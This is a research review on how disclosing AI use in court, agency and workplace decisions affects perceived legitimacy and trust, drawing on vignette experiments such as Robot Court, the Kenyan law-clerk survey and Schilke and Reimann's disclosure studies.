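# How Disclosing AI Use Changes the Perceived Legitimacy of Consequential Decisions

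## What legitimacy and disclosure mean, and how they are measured

Courts, government agencies, employers and arbitrators (private judges chosen by the parties to a dispute) now use artificial intelligence in decisions about people's liberty, money and jobs. For example, a judge asks a chatbot to summarise the evidence, or a benefits office uses a program to score claims for fraud risk. Some decision-makers tell the people affected, while others don't, and a litigant or journalist sometimes finds out anyway. Courts and agencies depend on people accepting their decisions, so researchers have begun to measure how learning about the AI changes that acceptance.

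In an AI-assisted decision, a human is responsible for the decision and an AI system contributes research, a score, a summary or a draft. In a fully automated decision, the system decides and no human considers the individual case. The phrase "we use AI" could describe either, and a worried reader may well assume full automation.

### Why people accept decisions they dislike

Perceived legitimacy is how far people accept that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that the decision deserves to be followed. The best-known psychological account comes from Tom Tyler, who has studied courts and police for decades. Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, describes legitimacy as a property of an authority that leads people to believe it is "appropriate, proper, and just". People who believe this defer to the authority's decisions voluntarily, because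 they feel they ought to.

Tyler claims that this belief, and the obedience that follows from it, depend largely on procedure. People accept a ruling against them more readily when they think the judge reached it fairly. Procedural fairness here means how fairly people think a decision was reached, as distinct from whether they like the outcome.

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a lawyer, founded this line of research in the 1970s and cared most about control. They thought the best system lets the parties control how their case is presented and leaves the ruling to a third party. In an interview published by the University of Virginia School of Law, Tyler said the two might not recognise the field today because it puts so much weight on respect, dignity and whether the authority means well.

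*Mechanisms of Legal Effect* names four elements of procedural justice. Voice is the chance to tell one's side before the decision, and neutrality means that the decision-maker applies the rules consistently and without favouritism. These two concern how the decision is made. Respect and trust in the decision-maker's motives concern how the authority treats the person. Learning that AI was used could improve some of these judgments and worsen others. A claimant who learns that software read her file may doubt that anyone listened to her, but she may also expect the software to hold no grudge against her.

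*How do the courts create popular legitimacy* finds that public views of a court's legitimacy depend to some degree on whether it finds the truth and punishes justly, but most on its procedure. Within procedure, the strongest influence was whether people thought judges were trustworthy and concerned about members of the public. Voice and neutrality mattered less. If the same holds when a program contributes to the ruling, a court could adopt a more accurate and even-handed system and still lose legitimacy, because few people believe a program is concerned about them.

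Critics of Tyler's theory note that losers tend to rate the same procedure as less fair than winners do, so fairness ratings partly reflect the outcome. On contested public policies, whether people get the result they want also seems to affect their acceptance more than the choice of procedure does. Decisions about one person, such as a sentence or a benefit claim, are closer than these policies to the encounters with police and courts on which Tyler built the theory.

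The sociologists Eyal and Fu (2025), in *The Work of Legitimacy*, object to the concept itself. They argue that explaining legitimacy by the belief that a system is fair is circular if believing a system fair is much the same as believing it legitimate. They also return to Max Weber, who set the terms of the debate a century ago and observed that people often obey out of self-interest or helplessness, without believing in the authority at all. An applicant may sit through an automated interview simply because she needs the job, so a researcher can learn little from her compliance about what she thinks of the process. The charge of circularity applies most strongly to surveys that ask the same person how fair and how legitimate a decision was and then correlate the two answers. Experiments that change the procedure at random and measure the effect on the ratings are less vulnerable to it.

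### A right decision rejected, a wrong one accepted

Perceived legitimacy is separate from accuracy and lawfulness. Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit but earns slightly too much to qualify. The clerk types in her details and tells her only, "Computer says no." The refusal is correct, but she goes home sure that the office has cheated her. *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, 2020) uses this line, from the British comedy show *Little Britain*, to show what happens when an office reveals a decision and nothing else.

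Now suppose she earns slightly less and does qualify. A caseworker listens for half an hour, explains the rules, says he is sorry, and refuses the claim because he has misread her payslip. She thanks him, never appeals, and sees the decision as highly legitimate even though it is wrong.

Lawfulness can differ from both. If the statute gave her a right to written reasons, the clerk's correct refusal was unlawful because he gave none. So higher acceptance is not good in itself, because people who trust an office appeal less, which leaves more of its mistakes uncorrected.

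### How people learn about the AI

An institution can disclose its use of AI in a general public statement. For example, a court may announce that its judges may use AI to summarise documents, or an agency may list its systems on a website. Anyone who looks can find the statement, but the woman with the housing claim can't learn from it whether AI was used on her own file.

It can instead put a notice in the individual case, such as a sentence in her letter. A notice on the application form reaches her while she can still ask for a human, whereas one in the refusal comes with bad news, which may affect how she reads the notice.

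A disclosure can also explain how the system worked. In an example from de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, a bank tells a customer how much collateral a loan of the size she wants requires, what percentage of borrowers with less have defaulted, how far she falls short, and that she can take her case to the clerk. They contrast this with an official who turns the screen round to show a claimant an inscrutable algorithm, which lets her see the whole process but understand no more than before.

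All three are disclosure, in which the decision-maker itself tells the people affected, or the public, that it used AI. In exposure, the AI use becomes known through someone else, such as a litigant who notices that a ruling cites a case that does not exist, or an auditor who goes through the contracts. Leaks are an older parallel. Mackeviciute (2019), in *Do We Really Care Who Opened the Door?*, studied how perceived legitimacy responds when outsiders release government information without the institution's consent. People who learn of AI use through exposure also learn that the decision-maker kept it to itself, and experiments on people who use AI in their work have found that exposure reduces trust in them more than disclosure does.

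A disclosure mandate is a law or binding rule that requires a decision-maker to reveal its use of AI. The form of disclosure it requires matters a great deal, because an agency can faithfully record its AI use in a public register but never mention it in letters to claimants.

### The attribution effect and the disclosure effect

Researchers measure reactions to AI by asking people to rate a decision's legitimacy, often from 1 (not at all legitimate) to 7 (completely legitimate). They use these ratings to make two comparisons that are easy to confuse. The attribution effect is the difference between ratings of the same decision when people are told it came from an AI system and when they are told it came from a human. The disclosure effect is the difference in ratings between people told that AI was used and people told nothing.

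In an invented study, everyone reads the same refusal letter. Readers who hear that a caseworker decided give it 5.2 on average, and readers who hear that an AI system decided give it 3.9. The attribution effect is 3.9 − 5.2 = −1.3. To measure the disclosure effect, the researcher needs a third group that hears nothing about who decided. Those readers' rating depends on who they assume decided.

| What readers who hear nothing assume | Told "human" | Told "AI" | Told nothing | Attribution effect | Disclosure effect |
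|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decided | 5.2 | 3.9 | 5.1 | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| It could be either | 5.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| Probably AI, and the office is hiding it | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 |

The attribution effect is the same in every row, while the disclosure effect ranges from a large loss to a small gain. An office therefore can't learn which row it is in from a study with only the "human" and "AI" groups. An office that already uses AI needs to know this, because its honest options are to mention the AI or say nothing. The attribution effect is relevant to the earlier choice of whether to use AI at all.

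In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), Akpinar and colleagues showed readers research abstracts with different statements, or none, about how much a language model had helped. Readers who saw no statement speculated about where the text came from. Disclosure settled that suspicion and made the abstracts seem more trustworthy. Abstracts written by a human and edited by a model were rated highest for clarity, while those written wholly by a model were rated lowest for quality and trust. Because the stakes are much lower for an abstract than for a court decision, the study shows only that failing to disclose AI use can cause suspicion, not how often it does so in a courtroom.

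*LLM or Human?* (2026), which also deals with scientific abstracts, summarises earlier work across several fields as showing that disclosing AI involvement often lowers trust and appreciation. It also varies disclosure separately from who wrote the text, which many studies do not do. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers usually attach different labels to items that were all made by humans. This design isolates the effect of the label, but it cannot show whether people would react to a real difference between human and machine work, or what happens when the label is false.

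Labelling some items also changes how people judge the unlabelled ones. In research on warnings attached to disputed content, people found unlabelled items more credible once some of the others carried a warning, and this effect persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles, and the AI label lowered trust only among those who believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI texts. A disclosure mandate could have a similar effect on court rulings. Once some judgments carry an AI notice, readers may assume the rest are purely human work, including those whose authors used AI without disclosing it.

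### What experiments can establish

In a vignette experiment, participants read short invented cases that differ in one or more details. Each participant is randomly assigned a version, so the groups are alike on average, and a gap in their ratings comes from the detail that the researcher changed. Vignettes are inexpensive to produce, so one study can vary the decider, the outcome and the explanation together. It can also tell some readers that a human decided and others that an AI did, which a real court could not do without lying to someone. The weakness is that the decisions don't affect the participants. They judge a stranger's refusal a minute after reading about it, in a text that may mention the AI in its first line.

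A field experiment is a randomized study of people facing a real decision. A benefits office could add a sentence about AI to half of its letters, chosen at random, and count the appeals. Unlike a vignette study, this takes into account whether people notice the sentence at all. But the office cannot tell claimants that a human decided when software did, so field experiments are better suited to measuring disclosure effects than attribution effects. The result also may not apply to other offices or kinds of claim. A fall in appeals is still ambiguous for the reason Weber gave, since some claimants will have accepted the decision and others will have given up.

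Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, reviewed research on whether open government makes citizens more trusting and found that the result varied with the research design. Observational studies, which compare people or places without assigning anything at random, frequently show a positive link. But open governments may also be better in other respects, which could explain some of that link.

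### What openness did before AI

Reformers opened up government partly because they assumed people would then accept its decisions more readily. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) tested this assumption with vignette experiments about decisions that representatives make in schools. They compared "fishbowl" transparency, where people can watch the whole process, with transparency in rationale, where decision-makers meet behind closed doors and then carefully justify the result. People were more willing to accept the procedure when they had insight into the reasons, and a careful justification afterwards was enough to produce this gain. Full openness did better only when the deliberation people saw was respectful and rational, close to a democratic ideal that few meetings reach.

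Jenny de Fine Licht, the lead researcher, went on to ask whether openness can do harm. In her experiment, described by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014), 1,032 participants read about a council that either closed a library to fund a non-profit or paid for crosswalks instead of traffic barriers. Some versions gave no insight into the decision, some gave reasons afterwards, and some described a fully open process. Participants accepted the library decision when it was very open, even if they disagreed with it. In the traffic case, full openness made participants more willing to protest, while reasons given afterwards made them less willing. De Fine Licht attributes this to openness forcing people to confront a trade-off they find taboo, between lives and money. A risk score that helps decide who waits for trial in jail arguably exposes a similar trade-off.

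Perceived openness may matter more than actual openness. De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* reports an experiment with 1,099 participants in which those who perceived a process as transparent judged it fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But their perception came largely from cues, such as an outside source calling the process open, and the process's actual openness had no direct effect on acceptance.

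Reviews of the wider literature find that transparency produces modest gains in trust. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022), a meta-analysis of 436 effects from 49 studies, puts the average effect of transparency on trust in government at 0.13, which is small but positive. The effect was weaker for transparency about decision-making, and weaker still when governments delivered the information by computer. Both conditions apply to a notice on an agency's website about its use of AI in decisions. Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen (2017), in *25 Years of Transparency Research*, reviewed 187 studies and concluded that transparency is better at reducing corruption, improving financial management and raising participation than at producing trust or legitimacy. Disclosure can therefore be justified even where it doesn't increase trust or legitimacy.

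These experiments mostly concern policies that humans made for a whole community, and they vary how much of the process people see. Participants are never told that a machine took part. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht extend the findings to AI by argument. They say that publishing source code and training data would overwhelm people with information, and that some would suspect the published code was not the code in use. They expect a short justification, with the name of someone answerable for the decision, to do more for perceived legitimacy. They would still let auditors and researchers inspect the system.

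De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht consider a serious objection, that officials may later make up reasons that look better than the real ones. They reply that officials who know they must justify themselves will weigh the decision more carefully beforehand, and they cite research on European Union lobbyists, who have to bring serious arguments even in private. This reply is more convincing for officials than for software. A program that writes a fluent explanation of a score has no reputation to protect, and the explanation may have little to do with how the system computed the score. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht say that their analysis rests on "a considerable number of assumptions and guesses".

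## Experiments on judges who use AI

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether Americans think an algorithm judges a case less fairly than a human does. It went beyond the transparency experiments by varying whether a human or a machine made the decision. The algorithm in these experiments decides alone, whereas American courts mostly use AI to help a judge. Later studies, one of them partly by the same team, cover judges who use AI.

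### Three cases that John Smith loses

Every vignette is about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In the first, he pays $2,500 for a camera, finds a smudge on the lens, and goes to arbitration when the retailer won't refund him. In the second, the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail because his family depends on his income. In the third, he waves a gun during a bank robbery, the teller dies of a heart attack, and he pleads guilty to manslaughter, which carries five to fifteen years. He is denied the refund in the first, denied bail in the second, and given the maximum sentence in the third.

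The cases call for different kinds of judgment. Whether a lens has a smudge is a question of fact, bail depends on predicting what John will do, and sentencing requires someone to judge how much he is to blame. The researchers thought people might accept an algorithm more readily for identifying the smudge than for sentencing.

Each participant read one case, in which three details varied at random:

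- The decider was a human or an algorithm. The text described both as highly accurate.
- John had a hearing or he didn't. Before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the text stated that the algorithm could thereby judge his "credibility and emotions".
- The decider's reasoning was easy to follow or it wasn't. In the easy version the decider used a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. In the other version, nobody could describe the process in simple terms.

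The last detail concerns whether John could trace how the decision was made. This differs from giving reasons, and neither version mentions a written explanation.

Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair. The first study, in September 2020, had 1,710 participants, whom a survey firm matched to the US population by age, gender, race and politics. The second, in March 2021, used only the bail case. It had a larger sample of 5,086 so that the researchers could test whether a hearing or clear reasoning raises fairness ratings more for a human judge than for an AI judge.

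People rated the AI judge 0.466 points lower than the human judge in the first study and 0.578 points lower in the second, a gap of about a tenth of the scale's range. This gap is an attribution effect, because every participant knew who had decided. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 points in the first study and 0.287 in the second, and reasoning that was easy to follow raised them by 0.305 and 0.295.

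The type of case made a bigger difference than the type of judge. In the first study, the average fairness score for refusing the refund was 3.59 for the human arbitrator and 3.24 for the algorithm. For bail the scores were 4.63 and 4.22, and for the sentence 4.97 and 4.42. So people thought it fairer for an algorithm to keep John in jail than for a human arbitrator to deny him a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, though the refund case also differs from the others because it is a dispute between a customer and a company.

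They also conclude that the gap between human and AI judges doesn't depend on what is at stake, but the evidence for this is weaker. The gap rose with the stakes, from 0.35 points for the camera refund to 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence. These differences could be due to chance, but the study was too small to distinguish a constant gap from one that grows by half between the refund and the sentence.

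### Can a hearing make up for an AI judge?

The paper's main proposal is "algorithmic offsetting", which means giving people who face an AI judge more procedure to make up for the missing human. In the second study, people rated an AI judge who held a hearing and reasoned clearly about as fair as a human judge who did neither. On average, the hearing and clear reasoning together added 0.582 points, slightly more than the 0.578-point gap they had to make up.

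This compares an AI judge under the most favorable conditions with a human judge under the least favorable. The averages below compare the two under the same conditions and are calculated from the paper's regression estimates for the second study.

| Bail case | Human judge | AI judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
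| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

The human judge was rated fairer than the AI judge in every row. A hearing made both judges look fairer but didn't narrow the gap between them, which grew slightly, though that could be chance. The AI judge with a hearing (4.30) still scored below the human judge without one (4.59).

Whether hearings and explanations can offset the lower perceived fairness of an AI judge therefore depends on what a court already offers. Chen and colleagues note that many human proceedings involve no hearing, and that hearings before an AI might be cheaper. If an office decides small claims on paper because it can't afford hearings, the public might see an AI that holds hearings and explains its decisions as no less fair. A defendant awaiting a manslaughter sentence normally gets a hearing already, so replacing the judge would lower perceived fairness by about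 half a point with no offsetting gain. Human judges could also use a flowchart if it makes decisions seem fairer.

Even the comparison between an AI judge with every advantage and a human judge with none is imprecise. About 630 people read each of the eight versions of the bail case, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points. The AI judge could still be slightly worse or slightly better than the human judge.

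The vignettes also described the algorithm favorably, as highly accurate and able to assess John's emotions. A real defendant might believe neither claim. The paper warns that a court could use its findings cynically, by holding hearings that never change the outcome or giving explanations that reassure people but aren't true.

To find out what causes the gap, the researchers also asked participants how often they thought the judge was right, whether the judge considered all the relevant facts, whether the judge understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good chance to speak. They estimate that beliefs about accuracy account for 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12% and the chance to speak for 2%. They infer that people may come to see AI judges as fair once the machines have proved accurate.

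That inference relies on a strong assumption that the paper acknowledges can't be verified. Someone who simply dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate it lower on both accuracy and fairness, and the analysis would then attribute to accuracy a gap that dislike caused. The text also told every participant that the algorithm was highly accurate, so a court that only announces its system's accuracy may not persuade many people. Participants weren't asked whether the judge cared about people like John, the quality that mattered most in the survey research on courts' legitimacy.

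### Adding a human to the algorithm

The 2022 experiments left out judges who take advice from an algorithm. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) added them in two experiments with 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The experiments compared a human judge, an algorithm and a "hybrid" procedure, in which a human reads the algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. Participants rated the hybrid as fair as the human judge.

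The researchers also varied the human's review, which was either thorough or brief, according to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice in the Dutch law journal NJB of a seminar on the research. The hybrid procedure closed the gap even when the human checked very little. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

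The ratings measure what readers think of the procedure, and readers who are satisfied with a brief review cannot know how many of the algorithm's errors the judge missed. A court that relied on the ratings alone could wrongly favour a judge who glances at a score and signs, because that takes less time and people find it just as fair.

### What 264 participants can show

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) ran a similar online comparison with 264 people. Their paper, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, was presented at the European Conference on Information Systems. Participants rated the fairness of a legal decision after learning that it came from a human, an AI or the two together. They rated the AI judge significantly lower on procedure and on how it treated the person, but rated the hybrid judge about the same as the human one.

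"About the same" could mean that people don't mind a judge using AI, or that the experiment was too small to detect that they do. If the researchers split participants evenly, with 88 in each group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread around the average). The gap between human and AI judges in the second Robot Court study works out at about 0.33 standard deviations. So even if the hybrid and human judges had identical average scores, the true penalty for the hybrid could be almost as large as the one Robot Court found for replacing the judge. If the true penalty were half the size of Robot Court's, an experiment like this would detect it only about one time in five.

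Demir and colleagues' sample was so small that their null result can rule out little more than a very large penalty. On its own, it would be a poor reason for a court to tell its judges that the public doesn't mind AI use. The finding is more credible because Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found the same in a follow-up with almost thirty times as many people.

### An AI law clerk in Kenya

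The Kenyan study also found no difference, but its design was much better suited to showing this. Kenya's courts have a backlog of about half a million cases, and its judiciary has said it is open to new technology. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots* reports a survey of 2,246 people, representative of the country by age, gender and region. The survey tested whether a court loses legitimacy when a machine does the work of a law clerk, who researches the law for a judge.

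Participants read about people who may have broken a rule. In one case, the government bans bodabodas (bicycle or motorcycle taxis) from shopping malls to protect shoppers. Martin sees a violent attack in a mall and rides his bodaboda inside to stop it. The court decides whether he broke the rule, guided by research from either "a legal researcher" or "a special computer program". The other cases involved a ban on sleeping in a train station, a ban on swimming attire in government buildings, and driving without a licence. Each participant judged one version of all four cases and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the court's decision was legitimate.

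Courts that relied on the program scored 3.49 on average, and courts that relied on the human researcher scored 3.51. The preregistered prediction was that there would be no difference. The Bayes factor indicates that the results were about 25 times as likely if the type of clerk made no difference as if it did. A penalty for using the program of more than about a tenth of a point is unlikely, given these data.

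The reasoning did matter to people. On average, they rated decisions that followed the rule's purpose 3.59 and decisions that followed its wording 3.40, although they preferred the literal reading in the bodaboda and licence cases. In the train station case, the program scored 0.12 points lower than the human, but with four cases, one result that weak could easily be due to chance.

The study is weaker evidence about AI than its title suggests, because participants never read the words "artificial intelligence". Some may have pictured a legal search engine, which courts have used for decades. Participants also read only a few words about the program, in a sentence about what the court decided. A notice saying that AI had helped to write the judgment would disclose its use much more plainly.

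### A lower score for judges who use AI, and differences by race

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, found that people generally rated judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who used AI. Their sample was 1,800 Americans, stratified by gender and by whether they were Black, Hispanic or White. Participants read about judges who relied on their expertise or used AI to varying degrees when deciding on bail or a sentence.

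Black participants reported more trust in AI-assisted decisions, and saw them as fairer, than White and Hispanic participants did. This difference between groups doesn't show that Black participants preferred a judge who used AI to one who didn't.

Fine and colleagues designed the study around the possibility that AI might either reduce or deepen mistrust of the courts. They cite a Pew survey in which 84% of Black adults said that courts and the police treat them less fairly than White people. Someone who expects bias from a judge may welcome a second opinion from AI. But Fine and colleagues also cite research showing that risk-scoring tools wrongly label Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones, so the same person has good reason to distrust AI.

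Other evidence on race is mixed. A 2024 US study by Kim and Peng, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that people generally preferred human judges but that racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judging more than the majority did. In the 2026 follow-up to Robot Court, adding a human to the algorithm closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. These findings may be compatible, because people who distrust judges might both object less to the algorithm and doubt that a judge will check it properly, though no one has tested this directly. A court that relied on the overall average would miss that its human reviewer reassures some groups more than others.

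### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they describe the AI's role differently. In the Kenyan vignettes, a human judge takes advice from either a person or a program, so the program replaces only the assistant. In the hybrid procedure, the judge also keeps the final say. Fine and colleagues compare a judge who uses AI with one who relies on expertise, so participants could easily conclude that the first judge has less expertise or isn't using it. Part of the penalty may also come from people's distrust of anyone who admits to using AI at work.

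Opinion polls fit this explanation. In a 2018 Pew survey, also summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use an algorithm to score the risk posed by people up for parole, and 42% found it acceptable. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) lists research by the National Center for State Courts and Thomson Reuters in which over 70% of the public supported AI for auxiliary tasks in court. The polls asked different people different questions, years apart, so the gap between them is only suggestive, but people seem to object more to a system that judges a person than to one that helps with supporting tasks.

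High stakes alone can't explain why Fine and colleagues found a penalty, even though a bail decision can put someone in jail for months and Martin's ride through a mall is a minor matter. The hybrid judge did as well as the human judge in experiments that included bail and sentencing.

The difference in country is harder to rule out as an explanation. Kenya has long court delays, which may make people there more willing to accept help of any kind, while Fine and colleagues' participants were American. But the two studies also used different cases, wording and rating scales. Separating these explanations would require running the same vignettes in both countries.

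Sample size also matters, as the ECIS experiment shows. A small study can miss a modest penalty or exaggerate it, because only an unusually large difference reaches statistical significance. Of the possible explanations, the wording of the AI's role has the most support, and courts can control that wording in their disclosure notices.

### The stage at which the algorithm enters

In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) divided a judge's work into four stages: finding the relevant law and arguments, analysing them, choosing between possible outcomes, and writing up the decision. For each stage, 269 Lithuanians picked the level of automation they thought would best ensure a fair verdict in most cases.

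| Stage | Judge alone | Low | Intermediate | High | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 10% | 20% | 39% | 27% | 2% |
| Analysing it | 14% | 49% | 19% | 16% | 1% |
| Choosing an outcome | 16% | 49% | 21% | 13% | 1% |
| Writing the decision | 18% | 46% | 17% | 17% | 2% |

People chose the highest level of automation for the stage in which the judge looks for information. For the other three stages they chose a level about half a step lower, with no real difference among them. Barysė and Sarel suggest that this may be because people are used to search engines, or because they worry that a judge who has already formed an opinion will look only for evidence that supports it.

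Respondents accepted more automation than the survey's labels suggest. In the survey, "low" automation at the last stage means that the program drafts the whole decision, including the reasoning, and the judge can accept the draft, edit it or write a new one. Almost half of the respondents thought this was the fairest arrangement, and about another third chose more automation. Only 18% thought the judge alone should write the decision. If people in other countries felt the same way, a judge who disclosed using AI to produce a first draft might face less hostility than judges tend to expect.

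There are reasons to doubt that they would. Barysė and Sarel recruited partly through Facebook groups, a legal news site and personal contacts, and their respondents already had fairly high trust in legal technology, averaging 4.7 out of 7. Four of the five options involved some automation, which may have steered people away from the one that didn't. Choosing the best arrangement in the abstract is also easier than accepting a particular ruling after learning that a program drafted it.

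The 53 respondents who worked in law preferred about a third of a level less automation of the last stage than others did. The authors suggest that lawyers may know from experience what a human judge adds, or may be protecting their income, since much of their work goes into persuading judges before the judges write their decisions.

Respondents who knew more about legal technology preferred more automation. Other research gives little support to the idea that the public will become more accepting of AI in court as it learns more. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, found no significant link between how risky people thought AI was and how much they felt they knew about it, or whether they used generative AI. People who saw AI as unfair tended to see it as riskier. Participants also worried that people who understand AI would benefit more from it than those who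 don't, which could make legal procedures less fair. For example, a litigant who knows little about AI might not realise that an AI summary could be challenged.

### People with a case of their own

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were onlookers with nothing at stake. To measure whether a hearing gave John a voice, Chen and colleagues had to ask participants to guess how he felt. A real defendant wouldn't have to guess, and might care much more about whether anyone listened.

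Onlookers also miss facts about a case. In the first Robot Court study, almost a quarter of participants misremembered whether John had had a hearing, one of the main facts in a short text. A litigant would remember the hearing but might well overlook a line about AI in a long judgment.

Barysė and Sarel come closest to surveying litigants. The 143 respondents who had been to court in some role did not differ measurably from the others in how much automation they preferred. But that group included witnesses, lawyers and people who had only watched. Just 24 had been litigants, 13 victims of crime and 4 criminal defendants, which is far too few to analyse separately. Even the litigants answered a question about most cases, rather than about a decision they had received.

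In a laboratory experiment on punishment, by contrast, people who had broken a rule could express a preference about who would punish them. They tended to prefer an algorithm when their violation was serious and they didn't know how severe the penalty would be. People rated penalties from humans and algorithms as about equally fair, except that a human who chose a milder penalty seemed fairer. The Robot Court experiments couldn't have detected this, because no judge in them gives John a mild penalty.

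## Thirteen experiments on people who admit to using AI

In the judge experiments, the researchers told participants about the AI. Outside the laboratory, people often hear about it from the person who used it, such as a professor who tells the class that software marked their tests. *The transparency dilemma*, published in May 2025 by management professor Oliver Schilke and marketing professor Martin Reimann, both at the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments on such admissions. The people who admitted using AI included supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and designers, and some experiments tested organisations such as investment funds. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not.

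### How much trust an admission costs

In one experiment, some students learned that a professor had used AI to grade a test, others learned that a teaching assistant had helped, and a third group was told about neither. The AI group trusted the professor less than either of the other groups did, according to a summary of the paper on Glessmer's website (2025). The drop was 16%, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a university news article that quotes both researchers.

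Because one group was told nothing, the experiment measures the effect of disclosure. Students minded less when a professor gave the marking to a teaching assistant than when the professor used AI, so they can't have been objecting only to delegation.

Ober also reports that investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after the designers admitted using AI. *Should You Tell Clients You Use AI?* (Clemens, 2026), an article on a freelancing website, gives the average gap across the experiments as 0.81 standard deviations. (Clemens counts 4,093 participants, while the university gives more than 5,000.) With a gap that large, a typical person who heard no admission reports more trust than about four in five of those who heard one.

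By this measure, the penalty for admitting to AI use was more than twice the penalty for replacing a human judge with an algorithm in the second Robot Court study, which was about 0.33. But Robot Court's participants rated whether a procedure was fair, while Schilke and Reimann's rated how much they trusted a particular person or firm. People may take an admission more personally than a change of procedure.

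### From admission to distrust

Schilke and Reimann argue that people who disclose AI use are trusted less because their conduct seems less legitimate. They use "legitimate" more broadly than researchers on courts do, for any conduct that seems desirable, proper or appropriate in its setting. A graphic designer can therefore lose legitimacy without having authority over anyone.

In Schilke and Reimann's explanation, people take for granted that professionals do their own thinking and writing. Admitting to AI use draws attention to a departure from this expectation. Listeners start to ask whether the professional did the work properly, which they might never have asked otherwise, and see the professional as less legitimate. They also trust the professional less, because people use legitimacy as a shortcut for deciding whom they can safely rely on. Schilke and Reimann add that following the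 rules earns a person little trust while breaking them loses a lot, so being honest about AI use gains less trust than the AI use itself loses.

In Studies 6 to 8, Schilke and Reimann tested the middle of this chain with several experimental designs and found that lower perceived legitimacy could explain the lower trust. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they then divided legitimacy into three judgments: whether the behaviour is typical, whether the person is committed to the job, and whether the person is authentic, meaning sincere and using their own judgment. They expected people to notice quickly that AI use is unusual, and only then wonder about commitment and authenticity.

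They began with written interviews, asking 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance, a human resources manager, had told them she now used ChatGPT to screen job applicants and draw up shortlists. Seventy-six of them had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. Some called it unusual, others accused her of "taking the easy route", and one complained that she would not "see the real person beneath".

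The answers fitted the three judgments neatly, partly because of how Schilke and Reimann worded the questions. One question defined legitimacy as doing one's job properly and another as doing the right thing and being sincere, so it isn't surprising that people wrote about effort in answer to the first and sincerity in answer to the second. The researchers acknowledge that the prompts made the answers somewhat less spontaneous. They also didn't analyse the 54 people who had no objection, although these make up 42% of the sample and the case involves people's jobs. ChatGPT scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scores and disclosed its use.

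In the next experiment, 94 participants imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed their coworker. Some saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the control group saw only a loading wheel. Participants then rated the director on typicality, authenticity, commitment and trust. One measure of trust was whether they would give him a task that was critical to them even if they couldn't monitor him.

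Average trust was 2.38 after the admission and 2.81 without it, a drop of about 15%, close to the loss for the professor. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to about twice as large. Schilke and Reimann repeated the experiment and found the same pattern.

They also estimated how much of the loss in trust each judgment explained. Perceived commitment alone accounted for 0.63 points, more than the whole loss of 0.43. This implies that among participants who thought the director equally committed, those who had seen the admission trusted him about 0.2 points more. The estimate is rough, but it fits a trade-off that Schilke described to Ober, in which openness gains some trust but what it reveals loses more. If that is right, an official who could convince people that she had put in the work might lose little trust by mentioning the AI.

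Schilke and Reimann assigned only the admission of AI use at random, so their estimates have the same weakness as those in Robot Court. They did not vary commitment or authenticity separately, and they say the links between these judgments are correlations.

### What softened the loss, and what didn't

In Studies 9 to 13, Schilke and Reimann looked for conditions under which the loss of trust disappears. Trust still fell when they tried gentler wording, such as stating that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output. This is probably the most discouraging result for courts and agencies that disclose AI use, because they are likely to rely on the same assurance of human review.

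The loss of trust also remained whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a mandate can oblige everyone to admit to AI use without protecting them from that loss. It remained, too, when participants already knew that AI was involved, which suggests that surprise is not the main cause.

Participants trusted a person who admitted using AI less than they trusted an AI system that did the same task alone, so a general dislike of algorithms can't explain the loss of trust either. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to uncertainty about which parts of the work the person did.

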